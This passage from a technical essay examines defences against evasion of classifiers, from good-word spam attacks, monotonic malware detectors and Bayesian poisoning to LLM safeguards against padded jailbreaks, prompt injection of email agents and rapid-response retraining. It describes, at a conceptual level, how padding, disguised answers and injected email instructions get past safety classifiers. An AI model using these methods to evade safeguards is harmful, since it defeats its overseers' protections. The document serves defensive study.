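A good-word attack can succeed with few added words when the filter gives a few words large weights. Spreading that weight over more words forces the spammer to add more of them.

The stronger penalty on large weights that Lowd and Meek tried is a standard training setting that adds w²/(2σ²) to the training loss for each weight w. Because the penalty grows with the square, one weight of 1 adds as much as four weights of 0.5, so training tends to divide the weight among words that occur together. Lowering σ² from 0.1 to 0.01 made the penalty ten times as large. Attacks then needed 60% to 100% more words, which raises the best attack from 9 words to only about 14 to 18. The number of test messages also rose, by at most threefold. Neither increase would hinder a spammer who can easily paste in a whole paragraph.

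Kolcz and Teo (2009), in *Feature weighting for improved classifier robustness*, aimed for even weights directly. One of their methods trains L linear filters on the same messages, gives each filter a different random selection of the words, and averages the resulting weights:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} w_i^{(j)}$$

Here w_i^(j) is the weight of word i in filter j. When a filter's selection leaves out a strong word like "pills", training puts more weight on weaker words like "cheap", so the averaged weights are more even. The extra computation happens only during training, because the averaged filter is still a single list of weights.

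Biggio, Fumera and Roli tested this method on a public collection of 2007 email (*Multiple classifier systems for robust classifier design in adversarial environments*, 2010). They also tried bagging, which gives each filter a random sample of the messages rather than of the words. They measured how evenly weight was spread across the words, on a scale from 0 (one word has all the weight) to 1 (all words have equal weight). A single logistic regression filter scored 0.309, and the most even combination scored 0.346.

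Bagging made both the logistic regression and support vector machine filters harder to evade. Training each filter on a random selection of words helped logistic regression slightly when enough filters were averaged, but never helped the support vector machine. Kolcz and Teo's strategy can in principle reduce accuracy on ordinary mail, but in this test accuracy stayed the same or improved slightly. However, the simulated attacker knew all the weights and could both add good words and disguise bad ones. Once the attacker could change enough words, every filter let all the spam through.

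It is also unclear how much evenness itself matters. *Randomized Prediction Games for Adversarial Machine Learning* (2016) compared several classifiers on the same 2007 mail, and only the two with more uniform weights resisted attack better. But *Adversarial Feature Selection against Evasion Attacks* (2020) compared evenness with difficulty of evasion in 200 small classifiers, and suggests that evenness may be a poor measure of security because it ignores how words are distributed in real messages. Choosing the filter's words for both accuracy and difficulty of evasion forced attackers to change more words, whatever the size of the vocabulary, and hardly reduced accuracy on ordinary mail.

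Spreading weight evenly across features also has a practical drawback. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017) points out that phones and other small devices need classifiers with few nonzero weights, which use less memory and time and make decisions easier to interpret.

A more systematic version penalizes the largest weight instead of the sum of squares. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) applied this to Android malware detection and got more even weights and better security than earlier methods. But Fleshman, Raff and colleagues report in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) that an attacker who knew the classifier and could only add features reduced its detection rate from 95% to 60%.

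### Training for the loss of the best words

Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, trained a classifier for the worst case in which an adversary removes its K most useful features from each message. They started from the support vector machine, a linear classifier whose training penalizes any message that it does not get right by a margin of at least 1. With label y (+1 for spam, −1 for legitimate mail), words x and weights w, the margin is y w·x. Their version first subtracts the K largest contributions to that margin:

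$$\text{loss}=\max\bigl(0,\;1-y\,w\cdot x+s_K\bigr), \qquad s_K=\text{sum of the } K \text{ largest } y\,w_j x_j$$

Suppose five words contribute 2.0, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, for a margin of 3.2. Removing the first word leaves 1.2. If each word contributed 0.64, the margin would also be 3.2, but removing one word would leave 2.56. Training with K = 1 therefore favors the even contributions. Unlike a general penalty on large weights, this method accounts for which words occur together in actual messages.

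On a public set of 4,601 emails, the method made fewer errors than an ordinary support vector machine even when no words were missing. But Globerson and Roweis trained on only 50 messages, which probably made the ordinary classifier overfit. On 5,000 emails from one researcher's own mailbox, the advantage lasted until about 20 words were missing. Beyond that, both classifiers did no better than always guessing the more common class. The researchers also chose K using messages that had lost as many words as the test messages, but a filter builder would not know how many words future spam will be missing.

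The method needs roughly one variable for every combination of message and word, so the computation grows quickly. Globerson and Roweis considered about 1,000 messages and 1,000 words feasible. Lowd and Meek's 500,000 messages and 290,000 features would require about 145 billion variables.

More importantly, Globerson and Roweis's method defends against deletion, which is the opposite of padding. A spammer deletes a feature by writing "V1agra", for example, so that the filter misses an incriminating word. The method might still help a little against added good words, because training also removes the best good words from legitimate mail, which discourages the filter from relying on any one of them. Globerson and Roweis did not test this, and a spammer could still add many weak good words.

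### Classifiers in which added words never help

The most direct answer to padding is to forbid good words from lowering the score. A classifier f is monotonic if adding features can never reduce its output:

$$x\le x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)\le f(x')$$

Here x ≤ x′ means that every feature present in x is also present in x′. In a linear filter that records which words are present, the condition rules out negative weights. In the earlier example, "cheap" and "pills" would still contribute 2.08 and 3.00, but "Monday" would contribute 0 instead of −1.61. The message would score 5.08 no matter how many good words were added. But a pharmacist's email to a colleague about cheap pills would also score at least 5.08, however much ordinary work talk it contained.

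Fleshman and colleagues trained classifiers by setting any negative weight to zero after each training step. Good words still influence where training places the threshold, but they no longer affect a message's score. The method works for both neural networks and logistic regression. It reduced successful evasion to exactly 0% against an attacker who knew the whole model but could only add content to existing spam.

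Fleshman and colleagues expect some loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs for most problems. Spam filtering is probably one of them, since Jorgensen and colleagues' filters that used only spam-like words never caught more than about three quarters of spam.

Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) measured how much accuracy a malware detector loses when added features can only raise its malware score, using more than a million programs, in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*. They sorted features by how easily a malware author could change them. Adding an unused library is easy, but removing one that the malware needs is hard. A trusted company's signature is easy to remove but hard to obtain, so they recorded the feature as "not signed" to ensure that removing a signature could also only raise the score. They dropped features that attackers could easily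 change in both directions, such as the internet addresses a program contacts, which left about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features.

On average over five test dates, the monotonic classifier detected 61.9% of malware with 1.0% false positives, while an ordinary classifier using all the features detected 74.6% with 0.9%. Incer and colleagues call this difference of about 13 percentage points the cost of security, but their comparison doesn't show how much of it came from the monotonic rule and how much from discarding half of the features.

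They recovered most of the loss by running both classifiers and flagging a program if either one did. The table shows the results for one test date. The last column is the share of programs that an attacker limited to the easy changes can't get past the system.

| Classifier | False positives | Malware detected | Detection guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.9% | 73.7% | None |
| Monotonic | 1.1% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
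| Combined | 1.1% | 72.9% | 55.9% |

The guaranteed share fell because each classifier had to use a stricter threshold to keep the combined false positive rate near 1%.

Microsoft adopted this arrangement in its antivirus software in late 2018. Its monotonic models also detect less malware overall than its ordinary ones, but one of them catches malware that the other models miss on about 200,000 devices a month. The monotonic models are immune to an attack in which researchers disguised malware by appending text from a computer game.

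### Why language models are harder to make monotonic

A word-counting filter still counts "pills" after a spammer adds other words. A language model isn't guaranteed to keep registering the payload, because it computes attention with a softmax, so padding can reduce the payload's share of attention without changing the payload's own attention score. Fleshman and colleagues found a similar problem in neural networks that use a softmax at the output to choose among several classes. An attacker can make the correct class look unlikely just by strengthening another one, so the researchers had to replace the softmax before their method could help.

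A limited form of monotonicity is possible for text added at the end. Such text can't change earlier activations, so if a detector keeps the highest token score so far, added text can never lower its score. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* applies the same principle to logs of a running program, where each new line may raise the estimated chance of malware but never lower it. This does not protect against padding placed before the payload.

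Full monotonicity also has a drawback, because added text can legitimately make a request harmless. If a user pastes in a threatening letter and asks for help reporting it to the police, a monotonic classifier that would flag the letter by itself must also flag the whole request. Developers would then have to accept more over-refusal or raise the threshold and miss more harmful requests.

### Features that an attack depends on

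A defender can look for features that the attack needs to work, instead of limiting how features count. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017) did this for malicious PDF files in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*. They call a feature conserved if an attacker cannot change it on its own without breaking the malicious function. Ordinary statistical methods for selecting features did not find these, so the researchers developed a separate procedure.

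They then retrained classifiers on simulated attacks. For classifiers based on a file's structure, this gave little protection against real modified files until the simulated attacks left the conserved features unchanged. Many of the earlier simulated attacks would have disabled the malware.

In *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling*, Hashmi, Patel and Yin (2026) looked for comparable features in attacks on AI email assistants. In a prompt injection, an email contains instructions meant for the assistant, such as an order to send information to a stranger. The attack succeeds only if the assistant does something its user did not ask for. Their detector therefore uses word-based scores along with features that compare the user's request with the retrieved email and the actions the email calls for. A logistic regression combines all of these into one risk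 score.

To test how much the detector relied on particular wording, the researchers replaced three benchmark-specific strings, including the target email address, in 500 attacks. The detector's recall fell from 0.928 to 0.916, or about 6 more missed attacks. Recall for a version that used only text and fixed rules fell from 0.824 to 0.554, or 135 more missed attacks. The comparison features were clearly less sensitive to these strings, although replacing three strings is a narrow test.

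The padding tests were less reassuring, because repeating words chosen for their strongly negative weights reduced recall, even with only about as much padding as attack text. Hashmi and colleagues don't give the size of the drop. Random harmless email text did not reduce recall, and the harmless emails with the lowest risk scores had only a modest effect. Lowd and Meek found much the same pattern 21 years earlier, which is unsurprising, since the detector guards a language model but is itself built from word counts and linear classifiers.

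This attack worked on the version that included the comparison features. If a mismatch between the request and the action adds 3 points, words worth −4 points can still outweigh it. So even if padding cannot change a feature, it can still change the verdict when the classifier adds that feature's score to the scores of features that padding can change. Blocking every mismatch regardless of the other features would prevent this, but every wrongly detected mismatch would then cause a false alarm.

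The comparison features also worked unevenly across benchmarks. With a strict threshold, they raised the F1 score on one benchmark from 0.182 to over 0.73. On another, a set of 1,272 attacks against agents with various tools, the detector caught only 2.33%. GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model with no special training for the task, caught about 75% at a similarly low false positive rate.

### Judging the answer

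The harmful answer is the closest thing a chatbot has to a conserved feature. An attacker can surround a request with any amount of text, but the attack fails unless the model produces something useful. A classifier that reads only the final answer doesn't process the padding in the prompt or the long puzzle-solving in the model's reasoning. Answers are also usually much shorter than the longest prompts, so checking them in segments produces fewer false alarms.

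The original Constitutional Classifiers system from 2025 included an output classifier that could stop an answer partway. Its developers wrote rules describing permitted and forbidden content, then had language models generate training examples from them. Together, the input and output classifiers increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

Output checks are also vulnerable to padding. An attacker can ask for an answer that surrounds the harmful part with harmless material. If the classifier averages over the answer, or if earlier text affects how it scores later text, its signal can weaken as it would for a padded prompt. The attacker can also get the model to disguise the answer.

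Cunningham and colleagues judge the answer together with the conversation, which makes an answer harder to disguise than it is when checked alone but brings the prompt's padding back into the classifier's input. Running both this check and an answer-only check would cover more attacks, but it would also take more computation and raise more false alarms. Two-stage screening cut the computation Cunningham and colleagues' system needed to about one-fortieth of what their original classifier for whole exchanges used.

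An agent's output includes actions, which have to be checked before the agent carries them out. Hashmi and colleagues argue that the later stages of an attack are easier to predict than the earlier ones. They trained on the first phase of a public prompt-injection contest and tested on the second. The F1 score was 0.053 for predicting whether an injected email would trigger any action, and 0.939 for predicting whether an action that did occur had the attacker's intended recipient.

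That contrast is probably misleading, because F1 is high whenever most cases are positive. A detector that always answered yes would score 0.939 if about 89% of the actions had the intended recipient. A better comparison is the chance that the detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where guessing gives 50%. This was 62.5% for the recipient and 70.4% for triggering an action, so the later stage was, if anything, slightly harder to predict. These scores are therefore weak evidence for checking an agent's actions, though there may be other good reasons to do so, such as being able to compare the recipient with the one the user named.

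### Training refusal on long inputs

Developers can also train the model itself to refuse harmful requests in long text, in the hope that refusal will come to depend on features that padding does not change. The Gemini attention probe gives some reason for optimism, since it missed far fewer attacks in long text after training on such text. But this result may not carry over to the model, which has to refuse a harmful request as well as detect it.

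Anil and colleagues tried training of this kind against many-shot jailbreaking. After they trained a model to refuse such prompts, the attack needed more examples but still worked when given enough of them. The training may affect harmless padding differently, because padding does not give the model a pattern of harmful answers to copy.

Training only on padded harmful requests could teach a model to refuse anything long. Hashmi and colleagues found a similar problem with wording. After training on two sets of attacks, their text detector wrongly flagged 65.2% of harmless texts that contained suspicious-looking words. Raising the threshold until it flagged only about 5% left one version of the detector with 36.9% recall on one of the attack sets. Adding harmless lookalikes to the training data worked much better. It cut the false positive rate to 0.6%, while the F1 score on the same attack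 set fell only from 0.770 to 0.730. For padded requests, the equivalent would be to add harmless requests in equally long text, on the same topics and with the same kinds of puzzles and documents.

### Out of reach or only more expensive to change?

Even the strongest guarantee here covers only certain changes. A spammer facing a monotonic filter gains nothing by adding words, but can still misspell "pills" or rewrite the offer. Fleshman and colleagues claim only that their method forces attackers to use a more laborious kind of attack. Incer and colleagues likewise aim to make attacks harder.

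Assumptions about which changes are hard can also be wrong. Incer and colleagues presumed that malware authors could not get a trusted company's signature, but Microsoft describes criminals who impersonated legitimate businesses and tricked certificate authorities into issuing them trusted signing certificates. Incer and colleagues' approved list of well-known signers might have excluded many of these certificates, but a classifier that trusted any valid certificate would have accepted them. Tong and colleagues also tested attacks that got around their conserved features. Their classifiers remained robust, apparently because the simulated attacks used in training covered a wide range of changes.

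An attacker using a language model needs the harmful content of the answer, but no classifier measures that content directly. A classifier learns a score from examples, and a different wording or format may lower the score while preserving the information. The attacker can therefore change any learned measure of harm, even though they may be unable to change the harmful content itself.

The defense then depends on whether evading it seriously hinders the attacker. A spammer can hide 18 good words in a message as easily as 9. Disguising a technical exchange is a real hindrance because it can make the model's answers less accurate, as it did with Claude Opus 4, though a more capable model might lose less accuracy.

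## How often must a defense be retrained, and on what?

When attackers find a way past a classifier, its builder can collect examples of the new trick and train on them. Lowd and Meek found no other effective remedy for good-word attacks. But the builder can do this only after someone has found the trick, and it may not help against the next one. So the builder must retrain quickly, on examples that resemble what attackers will do next.

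### Retraining on padded spam

A good word stops helping spammers once enough spam contains it. In the earlier example, "Monday" appeared in 1% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail, which gave it a weight of −1.61. If spammers add it to their messages until 5% of spam contains it, the next round of training will set its weight to 0. At 10%, the weight will be +0.69, and the word will make a message look more like spam.

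Lowd and Meek tested retraining by splitting their 10,000 newest messages into two random halves. They padded the spam in one half with good words and added that half to the 500,000 original training messages. Because 5,000 messages have little influence among 500,000, they tried adding up to 100 copies of each. They then padded the spam in the other half and ran it through the original and retrained filters. The table shows the change in the amount of spam blocked, relative to the original filters on unpadded spam.

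| Filter and attack | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, first good words found | −62.5% | +0.02% |
| Naive Bayes, strongest good words | −87.2% | +1.4% |
| Maximum entropy, first good words found | −99.8% | +0.3% |
| Maximum entropy, strongest good words | −99.9% | −0.15% |

Both filters recovered almost completely and blocked at least as much unpadded spam as before. The result is somewhat optimistic, because Lowd and Meek chose the number of copies that worked best on the test messages. A bigger limitation is that they did not report searching the retrained filters for new good words. They wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that a filter builder can retrain faster than spammers can find new lists.

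Jorgensen and colleagues varied the amount of padding in the training spam. When they added ten good words to half of the training spam, logistic regression's recall under the 500-word attack rose from 57% to about 75%, and naive Bayes's rose from 50% to about 66%. (These figures assume the reported gains are relative changes, as they are elsewhere in the paper.) Splitting messages by word type was still the best method, but its recall fell from 93% to about 88%, presumably because padding the training spam blurred the difference between spam-like and legitimate-looking words that the method uses to split messages. With 30 or more good words added to the training spam, padding a test message made the filters more likely to catch it.

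Ten words were enough because each message received a different random selection from the same list of 1,000. If a training batch contained 1,000 padded messages, each listed word would appear in about ten of them, so the filter would see nearly the whole list. Jorgensen and colleagues cautioned that retraining works only when new attacks use the same good words as the training examples. Splitting messages needs no examples of padded spam, which they considered an advantage.

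A detector trained on earlier attacks can do much worse on later ones, as a test by Hashmi and colleagues shows. They trained a detector to predict which malicious emails would get past the defenses in a prompt-injection contest. With a random split between training and test emails, its F1 score was 0.821. When they trained it on the contest's first phase and tested it on the second, the score fell to 0.457. The best possible threshold for the second phase would have raised the score only to 0.654. Predicting that every email would get past the defenses would have scored 0.653, since 48.5% of the second-phase emails did.

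Random splits are misleading because they put near-copies of the same attack in both the training and test data. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a safeguard for AI agents, avoids this by keeping all variants from one attack campaign on the same side of the split.

### How fast spam changes without a targeted attack

Filters also become outdated when nobody is attacking them specifically. Fawcett (2003), in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, combined an archive of one person's spam from 2002 with his own saved legitimate mail. Spam's weekly share of the combined mail ranged from 67% to 99%. In another user's mail, the daily share ranged from 32% to 90% within one month.

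This share determines the first term of the naive Bayes score. When the share rises from 32% to 90%, that term rises from −0.75 to 2.20. The increase of 2.95 is almost as much as the word "pills" adds in the earlier example.

The vocabulary of spam changed too. Words from a money-transfer scam, such as "nigeria" and "beneficiary", surged in one week of 2002. In April 2003, spammers heavily advertised playing cards showing wanted Iraqi officials, but the words specific to that campaign soon lost most of their value as signs of spam. Other words, such as "free" and "click", kept coming back, and "christmas" surged late in the year. A filter trained only on the latest few months of mail would therefore have to relearn "christmas" every winter.

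Fawcett did not give an overall rate of change, because researchers had no agreed way to measure one. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a malware study, offers a rough comparison. It trained one detector once, on three months of data, and retrained another every month. In the last two months of a 14-month period, the unchanged detector caught 96.2% of malware and the retrained one caught 99.5%. The unchanged detector's false positive rate, which should have been 0.1%, reached 0.62% in one month.

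Monthly updates were enough for this kind of gradual change, but a spammer with the right word list made Lowd and Meek's maximum entropy filter almost useless immediately.

### How long a trick stays open

A simple model shows why speed matters. Suppose attackers find a new trick every A days, and the defender closes each one D days after its first use. If D is smaller than A, the share of time during which some trick works is

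$$\text{exposed share}=\frac{D}{A}$$

If a new trick appears every 30 days and the defense takes six days to adapt, the system is exposed 20% of the time. Cutting the delay to three days halves that. If the delay is at least as long as the interval between new tricks, some trick always works.

Real attackers don't keep a schedule. If tricks appear at random times, some will overlap, and the exposed share becomes

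$$1-e^{-D/A}$$

The difference is small when the defender is fast. At a D/A of 0.2, the exposed share is 18% instead of 20%, but when D equals A, it is 63% instead of 100%.

The delay includes the time needed to notice the trick, gather examples, train, and test the new version before release. If noticing takes 20 days and the other steps take four, doing those steps twice as fast shortens the delay only from 24 days to 22.

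The number of new threats a team can handle also matters. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a safeguard classifier sold by the security company Sangfor. Updating it by hand took 40 to 90 hours per threat, so the staff could handle at most three or four new threats a month. In the two months from April to June 2026, 15 threats needed an update. At that rate, the backlog would have grown by about four threats a month.

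An automated system cut the work to 16 to 24 hours per threat, including about two hours of human work. Fifteen threats in two months is about one every four days, which gives a D/A of about 0.16 to 0.25. This excludes the time before anyone noticed the threat and the time for release review, so the true exposure was higher.

Some jailbreaks exploit a fundamental capability and will take a long time to patch. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreak severity allows a higher rating for these. Until a patch is ready, a developer can lower a classifier's threshold so that it blocks anything not clearly safe. Anthropic calls this extra blocking a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false positives.

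The model also measures time rather than harm. A spammer who sends ten million messages in the first hour has profited before the filter's next update, and someone seeking dangerous instructions may need only one good answer. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) warn that quick updates may be inadequate when a single answer can cause serious harm. Quick updates work better when each failure does little damage or when an attacker needs a long series of answers.

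### Learning a jailbreak from one example

Peng and colleagues tested whether a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing very few of them. They collected one successful example of each of six jailbreak methods. A language model then wrote variations on each example, with up to 1,000 attempts per method. The researchers trained a safeguard classifier on these variations and harmless requests.

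The attack success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks using the same methods and by 93.6% for modified versions that the training had not covered. These are averages over three models from 2023 and 2024. Without the generated variations, attacks still succeeded 12% of the time across both test sets, compared with about 1.3% with the maximum number of variations.

A defense that searched for characteristic text patterns did well against the original methods but lost more of its effectiveness against the modified ones than the fine-tuned classifier did. Jorgensen and colleagues warned about this weakness in retrained spam filters. The fine-tuned classifier apparently learned something more general than the attack's wording.

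Refusals of harmless requests rose only slightly, partly because Peng and colleagues set the classifier's threshold to keep the original rate. They also note that the classifier had probably never seen requests like those in this test before they retrained it on the same collection. Its false refusal rate might rise more on unfamiliar requests.

Many-shot jailbreaking was the method closest to refusal dilution. Its modified version used more examples, and therefore longer prompts. But many-shot prompts contain harmful examples that a classifier can learn to recognize, so the results provide little evidence about padding made entirely of harmless text.

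### What each round of training should contain

The Sangfor system follows a similar procedure in a commercial product. Staff first confirm at least 30 examples of a threat by hand, partly to keep attackers from corrupting the training data. Language models then generate about 4,000 new examples, half of them harmless. Ming and colleagues report the shares of harmful and harmless test cases that the classifier flagged before and after it was trained on two of the threats.

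| Threat | Harmful flagged, before | Harmful flagged, after | Harmless flagged, before | Harmless flagged, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helping people gamble | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Requests framed as role-play | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

The old classifier missed most of the gambling requests. On role-play requests, it caught nearly all the harmful ones but also blocked two thirds of the harmless ones. A developer who measured only missed attacks would not have noticed the overblocking.

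The harmless examples have to be similar to the harmful ones. Hashmi and colleagues trained their detector on such lookalikes. For gambling, they included requests for material that discourages gambling, so the detector could not succeed just by recognizing the topic.

When Ming and colleagues retrained the classifier only on examples that the old version got wrong or was unsure about, the new version flagged 8.8% of harmless gambling-related requests instead of 1.5%, and it missed more of the harmful ones. The best mix included some examples the old version already handled well. Each round trained a fresh model on the data from all previous rounds, which kept scores on earlier threats high.

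But training on earlier threats did little to prepare the classifier for later ones. Its F1 score on requests disguised as mathematical notation rose only from 58 to 69 over five rounds of training on other threats, then reached 97 after one round that included such requests. Scores on the other threats that came up after the first round rose by similar or smaller amounts before the classifier was trained on them. The system closed 14 of its 15 threats in two months, but mostly one at a time.

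A single round of retraining may cover padding more easily than these disguises. A spam filter has to learn each new good word separately, because a word that nobody has used in spam keeps its negative weight. But a detector that learns to keep its attention on the payload might resist many kinds of padding at once. The Gemini attention probe trained on long text did this for attacks hidden in computer code, though it might do worse with other kinds of padding.

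### Nobody reports a successful jailbreak

Lowd and Meek could retrain their filters because Hotmail users had volunteered to label their mail. People who receive spam have a good reason to report it and can usually recognize it at a glance. But someone who gets a harmful answer out of a chatbot wanted that answer and has no reason to report it, and anyone harmed later will probably never see the conversation.

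Users report opposite errors in spam filters and chatbots. A mail user sees every spam message the filter delivers but may never check the junk folder for legitimate mail. A chatbot user sees every wrongful refusal, while successful jailbreaks go unreported. A developer who retrained a language model only on user complaints would therefore tend to make it refuse less.

Some attacks on language models have victims who might complain. If a malicious email tricks an AI assistant into sending someone's private files to a stranger, the files' owner has good reason to report it. Businesses that build products on a model can also report attacks, as email recipients report spam. Ming and colleagues give the example of a bank that notices gambling requests getting past the classifier.

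Even when someone announces a jailbreak, it can be unclear whether it succeeded. Schneier wrote in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (June 2026) that people had bypassed the model's cybersecurity restriction within days of its release. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic disputed one researcher's claimed jailbreak, saying that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Settling such a dispute takes subject experts and access to the logs, whereas a mail user can label a message with one click.

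### Finding missed attacks in the logs

Developers can search stored conversations for attacks that their safeguards missed. Peng and colleagues' method depends on such searches, because they assume the developer can recognize jailbroken answers after the user has received them. Later checks can be slower and use more computation than live ones. To catch padded requests, a developer could split each conversation into many overlapping pieces and check them all, which might take too long while a user waits.

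Reading random conversations would rarely uncover a successful jailbreak. If one conversation in 100,000 contained a jailbreak, staff reading 1,000 a day would need about 100 days on average to find the first. Developers therefore need a way to choose which conversations to examine.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *AdaptiveGuard* that Llama Guard caught 72% of plainly worded unsafe prompts but only 12% to 50% of the same prompts after three kinds of disguise. Their own system treats prompts that look unlike its training data as likely jailbreaks and automatically trains on them. It reached its best performance against a new attack after a median of two updates, though some attacks took up to 38.

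This approach fails when an attack looks ordinary. Ming and colleagues tested it on their six threats, and for two kinds of misinformation it detected nothing unusual and never updated. Padding could cause the same failure, because the system averages a prompt's activations over all its tokens. A short harmful request in a long ordinary document might barely change that average, so dilution could hide an attack from both the original safeguard and the search for attacks it missed.

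Sangfor's system also looks for unusual conversations, but it groups similar ones and alerts staff only when a group reaches 30. This keeps staff from spending time on isolated oddities, but they may never notice a careful attacker who succeeds only a few times.

*Persona Guardrail* describes having a stronger model label the conversations a developer has selected, without seeing the original safeguard's decisions. A separate review then examines the cases where the two disagree and a sample of those where they agree. The sample of agreements matters for refusal dilution because the same padding could fool both models.

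### Paying people to attack, and automating it

Developers can also pay people to report jailbreaks. In one program, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more over two months trying to break a prototype of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. A later program offered up to $25,000 for a jailbreak that worked across many topics on an unreleased version. Anthropic's ongoing program also tests whether the company's monitoring systems detect the jailbreaks. This helps with the missing labels, because the company can compare the jailbreaks that testers report with those its monitoring found.

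Automated attackers can search continuously. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes training a language model to attack the company's browser agent. The attacking model tests each attack in a simulator and receives the agent's full reasoning, which outside attackers cannot see. When the attacking model finds a new kind of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it and releases the improved version. OpenAI calls this a rapid response loop but does not say how long a cycle takes. It also says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved.

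Developers publish few figures on how quickly they update their defenses, and those few are hard to compare. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it had fixed flaws in its agent within one business day of learning about them. But those attacks partly relied on conventional software vulnerabilities, which engineers can repair without retraining a model. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a defense that can update itself weekly or monthly by collecting popular public datasets of jailbreaks. It can learn about an attack this way only after someone has published the attack and others have taken an interest.

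Generated examples, like those used to train the first Constitutional Classifiers, can be made before anyone finds an attack. Anthropic reports that those classifiers reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%. However, the quality of the examples depends on the models that write them. The one threat Sangfor's system failed to resolve involved a language with little available training data, in which the generating models were weak.

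Padding suits this method well. A developer who inserts a known harmful request into a harmless document already knows the correct label for the result. Chen and colleagues and Kramár and colleagues built their long test inputs in much the same way. A developer could produce thousands of such examples, in many lengths and styles, before any attacker tried them. But real attackers also reword their requests to fit the padding, as Zhao and colleagues did, so examples that leave the request unchanged would cover only part of the attack.

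## Can attackers turn retraining against the defender?

A classifier that learns from attacks gets some of its training examples from attackers. A spammer can't choose how a message is labeled but chooses every word in it, and the next version of the filter learns from those words.

### How Bayesian poisoning works

Suppose "Monday", "meeting" and "report" each appear in 1% of spam and 5% of legitimate mail. Each word then has a weight of −1.61, so a colleague's email containing all three scores −4.83, far below the blocking threshold of 2.20 used in the earlier example. Poisoning changes this in four steps:

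1. Spammers pad their messages with the three words.
2. Users report the messages as spam, or the filter catches them itself.
3. The filter retrains on mail in which 20% of spam contains each word, so each weight becomes ln(20/5), or +1.39.
4. The colleague's next email scores 4.16, and the filter blocks it.

The same process makes retraining work against good-word attacks. Retraining starts to harm legitimate mail when the padding is more common in spam than in real mail.

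Spammers can benefit indirectly when a filter blocks legitimate email, because people who lose enough of it may switch the filter off and then receive all the spam.

### Did spammers do it?

Graham-Cumming pointed out that companies' opinions on poisoning in 2006 matched what they sold. Postini and Cloudmark sold other kinds of filters and warned that innocent words could defeat Bayesian ones. Process Software, which sold a Bayesian filter, said that such tricks had little if any success, although they appeared very often in spam.

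Graham-Cumming's review of the published tests includes a 2004 experiment by Stern, Mason and Shepherd, who added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. Precision, the share of blocked messages that were actually spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Stern and colleagues proposed ignoring common words, or giving a nearly neutral score to any word an outsider could guess. The filter would then rely mostly on the personal words that Graham had expected to protect it.

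Graham-Cumming also tried poisoning a filter in the opposite direction, to get spam delivered. He sent it spam messages that each contained one made-up word. These messages increased the total amount of spam in the training data, so a real spam word like "pills" appeared in a smaller share of it and counted less as evidence of spam. The filter's recall fell from 99.80% to just under 97%, but getting 101 spam messages through took 341,700 extra messages. A filter can prevent this by deleting rare words or by not training on its own classifications. He concluded that poisoning was real but either impractical or defeatable.

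These were all experiments, but *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes real attempts to shift Gmail's filter. From late November 2017 to early 2018, spammers made at least four large-scale attempts by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Like Graham-Cumming's attack, these were meant to get spam delivered, which is how spammers make money. Neither author documents a campaign by spammers to get legitimate mail blocked.

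### Poisoning 1% of the training mail

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) how much damage such a campaign could do. They attacked SpamBayes, which first gives each word w a score between 0 (legitimate) and 1 (spam):

$$P(w)=\frac{s(w)}{s(w)+h(w)}$$

Here s(w) is the share of training spam that contains the word, and h(w) is the share of legitimate training mail that does. SpamBayes moves the scores of rarely seen words toward a neutral value and ignores words that score between 0.4 and 0.6. It then combines at most 150 of the most extreme scores into a score for the message.

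Suppose the training mail contains 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a project's name appears in 20 of the legitimate ones and no spam. The name's spam score is 0. If an attacker sends 101 spam messages containing the name, its score rises to 0.83. If those messages also contain a common word, previously found in 1,500 spam and 2,000 legitimate messages, that word's score rises only from 0.43 to 0.44. Poisoning therefore works best on rare words, which include the personal ones that Graham relied on. An attacker who can't guess those words can include every word in a dictionary.

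Nelson and colleagues called this a dictionary attack. They trained SpamBayes on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a collection based on Enron mail. They added 101 attack messages, about 1% of the total, each containing the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet posts. SpamBayes then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, which would make most people stop using the filter. A standard English dictionary did less damage because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

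The 1% figure understates the attack's size. When about 2% of the messages were attack messages, those in the Usenet version contained 6.4 times as much text as all the original mail. A limit on message length would have stopped this version, although an attacker could spread the words over many shorter messages.

Their focused attack aims to block one email. A dishonest contractor, for example, could send the victim spam containing the names of rival companies and their products, so that the retrained filter blocks the rivals' bids. A well-informed attacker kept the chosen email out of the inbox 90% of the time. An attacker who guessed only 30% of its words changed its classification 60% of the time, though sometimes only to "unsure". Partial guesses worked because the guessed words' scores rose a lot, while the other words' scores fell only slightly. These percentages come from just 20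 target emails.

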